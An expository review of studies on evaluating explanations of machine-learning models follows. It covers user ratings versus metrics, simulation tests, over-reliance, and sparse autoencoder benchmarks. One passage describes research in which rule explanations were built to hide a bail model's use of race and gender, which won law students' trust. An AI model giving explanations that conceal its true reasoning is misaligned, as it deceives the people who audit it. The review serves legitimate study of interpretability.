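If formal scores predicted people's ratings, researchers could do without questionnaires. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores predict ratings, using three datasets on edible and poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels, and heart disease. Their models were XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees and are not neural networks. They generated counterfactual explanations with one method and chose 85 that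 covered a wide range of formal scores.

Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 people online, and each person rated 12 explanations, which gave about 24 sets of ratings per explanation. Participants said whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers were closely related, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score. They compared the ratings with seven standard metrics.

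| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed case to the five nearest cases in the training data |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | How confidently the model and a second, separately trained model assign the new class |
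| Trust score | How much closer the changed case is to its new class than to any other |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features, according to SHAP, belongs to features that changed |

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality scores. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1.

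The pattern also changed between datasets. On the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. On the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52. On the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant. With 126 correlations in total, about six would be significant by chance.

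Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity. Participants answered from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number is a better rating. The researchers do not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they did not reverse it, the preferences are the opposite of what they conclude. Either way, diversity was associated with better ratings on one dataset and worse ratings on the other.

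Combining the metrics did not reliably help predict people's ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and measured how well each predicted the ratings of explanations it had not seen. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average rating. The average score was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. Random forests did better at predicting satisfaction on the heart disease data, where their highest score was 0.33, with three metrics. Adding more metrics lowered the score. The 0.33 may be partly due to luck, because it was the best of 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

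With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects, meaning correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric good enough to replace human ratings would show a large effect. That is a fair answer for single metrics, but a sample this small also makes it hard to fit a model that combines seven of them. The ratings were also noisy, which limits how well any metric could have predicted them. Individuals agreed little with one another, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable.

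Liedeker and colleagues used only counterfactuals that changed the model's prediction. All 85 were therefore faithful to the model in that sense, so approval and faithfulness did not conflict in this study. The ratings varied for other reasons, which the seven metrics mostly did not capture.

### Approval by experts

The practical reason to have people rate explanations is that they cannot use ones they do not understand or accept. In interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users could not understand technically correct explanations, and one wanted "concrete examples, not theoretical explanations". But an expert in the same study warned that a false explanation could be more dangerous in medicine.

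Experts may also recognise bad reasons in an explanation. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with law students and a model for bail decisions. The students first said which facts such a model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while previous jail time and missed court dates topped the list to include. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not previous jail time or missed court dates.

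The model was a set of if-then rules, so students could read it directly. The study also used three explanations of the model, each a different set of rules that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of defendants. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
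|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap is very large. The students rejected the model when they could see the bad reason and accepted the model when the explanation left that reason out. Rules that leave out race and gender can still reproduce the model's decisions because other facts about a defendant are correlated with them. Checking the explanations against the model's outputs would not have exposed the misleading ones, because all three matched the outputs almost equally well. When six other students could explore different explanations of the model, only one trusted it.

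*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that designing explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. People may also judge formal tests by their own expectations. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique* (2026), and one said of automatic scores for explanations, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it."

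### A network that is right for a strange reason

Some models classify images correctly using evidence that no person would cite. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and masked each photograph one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels were left. Three networks still classified 92% to 95% of the test images correctly, about the same as with full photographs. Four people who tried 100 of the reduced images were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

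A faithful heatmap of a reduced image has to mark scattered pixels, because nothing else remains. This is less certain for the full photograph, since the network may also use other pixels when they are present. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the reduced images alone and got similar accuracy. They conclude that the remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns. But Rong and colleagues, using the same image collection, found that the positions of removed pixels can themselves reveal the class, which may explain part of this result.

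If a network relies on such pixels to recognise a bird, a heatmap that marks them would overlap poorly with a person's outline of the bird, and people would probably find it unsatisfying. A false heatmap that traces the bird would match the outline better and probably satisfy people more. This is a prediction, because Carter and colleagues did not collect ratings, but the law students' answers give it some support. If it is correct, choosing the method people prefer would in this case mean choosing the one that hides how the network works.

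The argument from expertise is stronger. Someone who saw the scattered pixels would have good reason to worry that the network might fail on photographs from another source. Their disapproval would help in judging the network, provided other tests had already shown the heatmap to be faithful. It would not prove the network wrong, because a strange pattern can still be reliable.

Experts can tell more from an explanation when they recognise what it shows. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. A dermatologist who saw a heatmap highlighting the ruler could have identified the problem immediately, even though the heatmap would have scored badly for overlap with the mole.

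## Whether explanations help people predict and decide

A dermatologist who noticed that a skin cancer network relied on rulers could predict its diagnosis for the next photograph that contained one. Researchers can use such predictions to measure what people have learned from an explanation without asking for their opinion of it. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which people change one feature themselves to try to switch the model's prediction.

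### Controls for a simulation test

People can often predict a model's outputs without understanding the model. They may learn enough from examples alone, so experimenters need a comparison group that sees the same examples without explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also gave one group uninformative heatmaps, in case any heatmap makes people pay closer attention.

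An explanation can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME's explanations can include a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. Colin and colleagues imagine a method whose heatmaps merely encode the predicted class, so people would predict the model's output perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. The experimenter therefore has to hide the model's output during the test, and either hide the explanations too or make sure they don't reveal it.

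People can also predict a model's answer from general knowledge. Most people recognise a husky, and a good classifier will usually answer "husky" too. One remedy is to choose test images so that the model gets half of them wrong. With two classes, someone who just names the animal will then match the model only half the time.

### Film reviews and incomes

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first simulation tests to combine a baseline without explanations, hidden answers and a balance of right and wrong outputs. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two trained undergraduates made 2,166 predictions.

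In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

Besides LIME, the students used Anchor, which gives a short rule such that inputs meeting it nearly always get the same output; a prototype method, which shows a similar known case; and a "decision boundary" method, which lists edits that would change the output. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the students' accuracy. The first two columns of numbers group the results by data, and the last two group the same results by test.

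| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, an average of one would be significant by chance. The margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they got the counterfactual right.

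Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students always did the round without explanations first. They had therefore seen the material twice by the second round, and practice alone may have helped. Colin and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning different people to each condition.

One failure in the counterfactual test shows what the explanations left out. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive rating very likely, which didn't help predict the rating once that word was replaced. LIME gave all three changed words tiny weights, so its explanation didn't indicate that replacing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 predictions were correct.

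### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test on images, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. The score for a method is

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}$$

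combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

The first of three tasks used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, much like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. The second used leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot easily tell apart. The third used ImageNet images of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. Scores significantly better than those with no explanation are in bold.

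| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people predict a classifier's output. In the last round with wolves and huskies, people trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those trained without explanations. But the best method depended on the task, and no method helped with the foxes. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had similarly found that LRP's maps helped people notice some features a network responded to but helped them very little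 in predicting its output for new images.

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's utility with its faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Some of the methods that helped people least scored among the best on the deletion test. With only six methods per task, a weak negative trend could easily be due to chance, but a strong positive one should have been visible.

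Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer can't tell whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and the foxes' regions looked very much alike for every method. The explanation is plausible, but the study had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

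### Deciding whether to trust an answer

Someone who can predict every output of a diagnostic network may still not know which diagnoses are wrong. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers therefore show people the model's answer and ask them to accept or reject it. This creates a risk of over-reliance, in which people follow wrong advice because it comes with an explanation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had usually paired people with a much more accurate model. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so the best policy was to use the model without people.

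Bansal and colleagues chose a model about as accurate as the people it assisted. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered law school admission questions. People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

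Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether an image network's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence, and in most cases a further aid. The aid was either a heatmap from Grad-CAM or a similar method, or the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the image being labelled. A control group saw heatmaps from a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the network.

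On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a simple rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps reached about 87% to 89%. People who saw the control heatmaps scored within that range, so the gain doesn't show that information about the network helped. On photographs of dog breeds, people who saw heatmaps did worse than the rule, while people who saw similar pictures did slightly better than it (82.9% against 81.1%).

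In the full dog test, the similar pictures instead lowered accuracy, from 61.7% to 57.2%. Two-thirds of the labels in this test were wrong because the researchers had included many of the network's errors and images altered to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues report that people who saw explanations of the network tended to accept more of its labels. Doing so helps when most labels are right but hurts when most are wrong, which may explain why the two tests had different results.

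Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each in *HIVE*. On photographs of birds, people shown one prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap judged 72.4% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. With each of the other three methods, people also accepted more than half of the wrong predictions as correct.

Kim and colleagues then showed people four possible predictions with their explanations and asked them to choose the correct one. They hid the species names so that people could not use their own knowledge. Without explanations, people could only have guessed, so the researchers compared the results with the 25% expected by chance. With Grad-CAM, people were right 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was correct, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. Yet participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if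 it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these studies departed from how ProtoPNet and similar patch-matching models work by hiding how strongly each patch matched. This weakens the studies' results for those models but not for heatmaps.

### Ratings, predictions and formal scores compared

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of evidence for the same explanations. They assigned each of 166 information technology graduates to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with saliency maps, estimated the network's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. The table includes four of the seven formal metrics.

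| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Average sensitivity (low is good) | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
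| Share of the map on the object (high is good) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM gave the best estimates of accuracy, and its users made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven metrics. So the best method depends on which kind of evidence a developer consults.

Grad-CAM's advantages were small and may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Kares and colleagues drew Grad-CAM's maps over a clearly visible copy of the photograph, LIME's over a faint copy, and guided backpropagation's over no copy, although everyone could see the original photograph above the map. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

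Within each method, Kares and colleagues checked whether images with better formal scores led to better estimates of accuracy. Of 21 relationships, 12 were significant, and by their count, better scores went with worse estimates in seven of those. One example was the insertion score for LIME.

Two of these seven may be misreadings. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as a sign of a concise map, but in Quantus, the software they used, a high score normally means that a map concentrates its credit on few pixels. That would explain why their two complexity metrics rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. More importantly, the formal scores took only 12 values per method, one for each class. Some classes may have been easier to judge, so the individual relationships are weak evidence in either direction.

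### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

Real explanation methods differ in both appearance and faithfulness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues made their own heatmaps for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and varied only how correct the heatmaps were.

The researchers generated wavy lines of 200 points, called time series, by adding up random steps. Each line also contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random position. The random steps produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the important one without help. The participants believed that an AI was classifying the lines, but there was no AI, and the researchers knew the exact rule.

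A heatmap marked the important region. In the fully correct condition, it covered the whole peak or valley, with some noise added to make it look realistic. In the other conditions, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the region, along with some irrelevant points next to it. The heatmap looked the same for peaks and valleys, so it could stay on screen during the test without revealing the answer.

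Each of 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree saw heatmaps from one condition. They predicted the class of 20 lines and learned the right answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness of heatmaps | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
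| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and also lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a loss of two or more correct answers in 20. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap make little difference.

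The levelling off may instead have occurred because accuracy was already close to chance at 70% and had little room to fall. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at .066 and .081, which also fits a steady decline that stops at chance. A task on which people still did fairly well with poor heatmaps would help distinguish a threshold from a steady decline.

The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of .148 (about three answers in 20) to a gain of .017. This is unfortunate for developers, because Baer and colleagues consider it plausible that real methods differ by this much.

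Even with perfect heatmaps, people fell into two groups, and 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 answers right while many others stayed near chance. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who did well rather than lowering everyone's score equally. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right.

The heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to work out that the direction of the bump mattered. Some never connected the highlighting to the line underneath. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all conditions described only the highlighting.

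People who predicted the answers well did not always name the right rule, and people who named the rule did not always predict well. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Because the shapes were abstract lines, some people may have learned to recognise the right one without being able to describe it. Others may have used the heatmap successfully while holding a false belief about the AI. In the 85% condition, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule got fewer than 16 answers right.

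### Why formal scores and human results differ

One possible reason for the gap is that differences in formal scores are often too small to affect people. The time-series experiment supports this for poor heatmaps, where going from 70% to 55% correct changed little, but it leaves the question open for good ones. Small differences can't explain the whole gap, however. In the study by Kares and colleagues, guided backpropagation's deletion score was nearly half that of Grad-CAM, yet its users did slightly worse. That difference in scores may itself be misleading, because the ranking on the deletion test changes with the replacement value.

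People may also be unable to read the explanations. The clearest evidence comes from BagNet, one of the models that Kim and colleagues studied. BagNet makes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each and chooses the class with the highest total, so people shown four of these heatmaps could in principle identify its prediction by picking the reddest. On birds, they identified it 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor faithfulness can't explain these results, because BagNet computes its predictions directly from the heatmaps.

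*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) had earlier reported a similar result. In its experiment, 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many people also stayed near chance with perfect time series heatmaps, although some of them may have made little effort.

Another reason is that people can solve some tasks without the explanation. Someone who can already see that a picture shows a bee-eater gains little from a better heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues found that people often judged labels correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, and that scores for overlap with the object correlated with people's accuracy at 0.22 at most. Those scores don't measure faithfulness, so the result provides little evidence about faithfulness tests. Easy tasks can hide a real difference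 between methods, but they cannot explain why people struggled with the time series, where general knowledge was useless.

Finally, the metrics may not measure what people need. The deletion test checks whether the marked pixels affect one output, but someone predicting the next output needs a rule that applies to new images. In the fox and "bittersweet" review examples, the explanations left out part of that rule. Even the perfect time series heatmaps showed only where the evidence was. The strongest evidence that this mismatch matters is the experiment by Yeh and colleagues on pictures with captions, where the formal test matched the participants' question and the best-scoring explanation also helped them most.

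## Scoring explanations of a network's internal features

Unlike heatmaps, sparse autoencoders are meant to show which concepts a network responds to. Researchers use them especially to study language models.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, often called neurons, which it updates at every layer. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept represented by its own combination of neurons, called a direction.

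A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the model's activity $x$ for one token into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activity:

$$z = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. There are typically 16 to 64 times as many features as neurons. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

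$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders learn features at several levels of detail at once.

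An autoencoder's training objective does not reward finding real concepts. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could rebuild its input perfectly with one active feature at a time, and explain nothing. Sparsity can also distort the features. A text about pigs is also about mammals, so it should activate both features. The autoencoder can activate one feature fewer by learning a feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs, a fault known as feature absorption. Someone who saw the "mammal" feature inactive might wrongly conclude that the model had missed that a pig is a mammal.

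### The main scores

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity. With $\bar{x}$ for the average activity, it is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0.

Automated interpretation resembles forward simulation, with language models in place of people and a single feature in place of the whole model. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, one language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and briefly describes the feature. Another reads the description and predicts which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The final score is the average over 200 randomly chosen features.

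That average gives every feature the same weight. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of features each, and found that the ten most frequently active features made up a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input. The features that contributed most were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A random sample consists mostly of minor features, so it can overstate how interpretable an autoencoder is in use.

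Sparse probing tests whether a known concept, such as positive sentiment, corresponds to one feature or a few. The experimenter finds the features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on the top one or few. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the model's output. The standard test, RAVEL, might replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but keeps its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages the success rates for changing the chosen fact and for leaving the others unchanged.

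A successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Editing one direction changed the model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit.

### SAEBench

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders, in seven designs and three sizes, on two small language models and compared them on eight tests. These include the three just described, a reconstruction score and a measure of feature absorption. Another measures how well an autoencoder can be used to remove the model's knowledge of biology without damaging its other knowledge.

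The remaining two tests switch features off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which, for example, profession and gender always go together. The experimenter switches off the features most associated with gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each class, such as each profession. Switching off the features for one class should make that class's classifier less accurate without affecting the others.

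Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity, although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed the activity more accurately. The original design, with the plain $\sigma$ above, did worst on reconstruction and on four other tests, but its less sparse versions outperformed every other design when the probe used a single feature.

Autoencoders with more features rebuilt the activity better and had higher automated interpretation scores, but most designs did worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders split concepts into ever narrower features. They advise against combining the eight results into one score, because users need different things and any weighting would be arbitrary.

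### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEBench can show which autoencoder is better, but not whether another kind of method would work better than an autoencoder. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares different kinds of method on four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

One half of the benchmark concerns circuits, the sets of internal connections that carry out a task. To test a proposed circuit, the experimenter replaces the activity everywhere outside it with the activity from a different input, such as the same sentence with other names. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model favours the right answer over the answer for the other input. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $N$ is

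$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full network. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of ten sizes and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. This is much like an insertion test on connections instead of pixels.

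The method that did best overall estimates the effect of each connection with gradients taken at several points between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. On one task in GPT-2, an older small language model, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits, where lower is better. Measuring each connection's effect exactly was sometimes worse than estimating it. In a network trained to contain a known circuit, the exact method identified the right connections less well than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples, since it is slow. The method also tests each connection alone, which can be misleading when parts act together, as in the film review model.

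The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the features that hold a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If the experimenter replaces the features for the carried digit with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. The table gives averages over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model.

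| Features swapped | Position of answer, simple questions | Position of answer, science questions | Country of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 77 | 74 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 69 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 55 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole list of neurons | 46 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

Sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons on all four variables, even though the experimenters used the same labelled data to select both. Distributed alignment search, in the first row, has an advantage because it learns its directions by maximising the test score on training examples. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point. The low scores for the carried digit may mean that the model doesn't carry a one at all, in which case no method could find it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*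 (2025) reports that, in a later competition, entries that combined several methods did well at finding circuits, and methods with non-linear components substantially improved the search for variables.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two practical uses, detection and steering, on 500 concepts. Detection means recognising which texts contain a concept, and is scored so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Steering means making the model write about the concept, usually by adding a direction to its activity. A language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

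| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA retrains the model by adding a small number of parameters, and Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method. Difference in means subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This simple calculation beat the autoencoders at both uses. Prompting the model was by far the best way to steer it.

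Much of the autoencoders' poor detection is due to the labels of their features. Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from these labels, which were written automatically and tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Using labelled texts to choose a feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only about as good as counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

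Defenders reply that AxBench did not use the autoencoders well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's result on the benchmark. This is good evidence that the features are more useful for steering than Wu and colleagues found. But LoRA was well behind prompting, and the new procedure needs supervision, while sparse autoencoders are appealing partly because they find features without it.

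The results also depend on what the autoencoder is compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss studies in which classifiers built on autoencoder features beat classifiers that used the model's activity on the last token only. In another study, part of that advantage disappeared when the comparison classifier could combine activity from all the tokens. All these comparisons start from a concept somebody has already named. An autoencoder might still help an investigator, human or AI, find something nobody had thought to look for.

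### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one. They began with artificial data whose correct features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four autoencoder designs with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, then looked for the closest match to each true direction.

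In the simpler version, every true feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

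The feature frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose help explain the second result. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without the rest. This cannot explain the first result, where all features were equally common, so the autoencoders must have found a different set of directions that rebuilt the data fairly well.

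TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features in the simpler version and 43% in the other, so the task was not impossible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK may also have benefited from being given the right limit. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a different artificial experiment, by Chen and colleagues, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the limit rose from 20 to 50.

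For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three random controls. The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the encoder. The second fixes the encoder at random values and trains the decoder. The third, called soft-frozen, trains everything but keeps each decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). These controls follow the same idea as the randomisation tests for saliency maps, but they randomise the explanation tool instead of the model.

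The best control scored within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder on each test, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B show that the probing and editing figures come from different controls.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
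|---|---|---|---|
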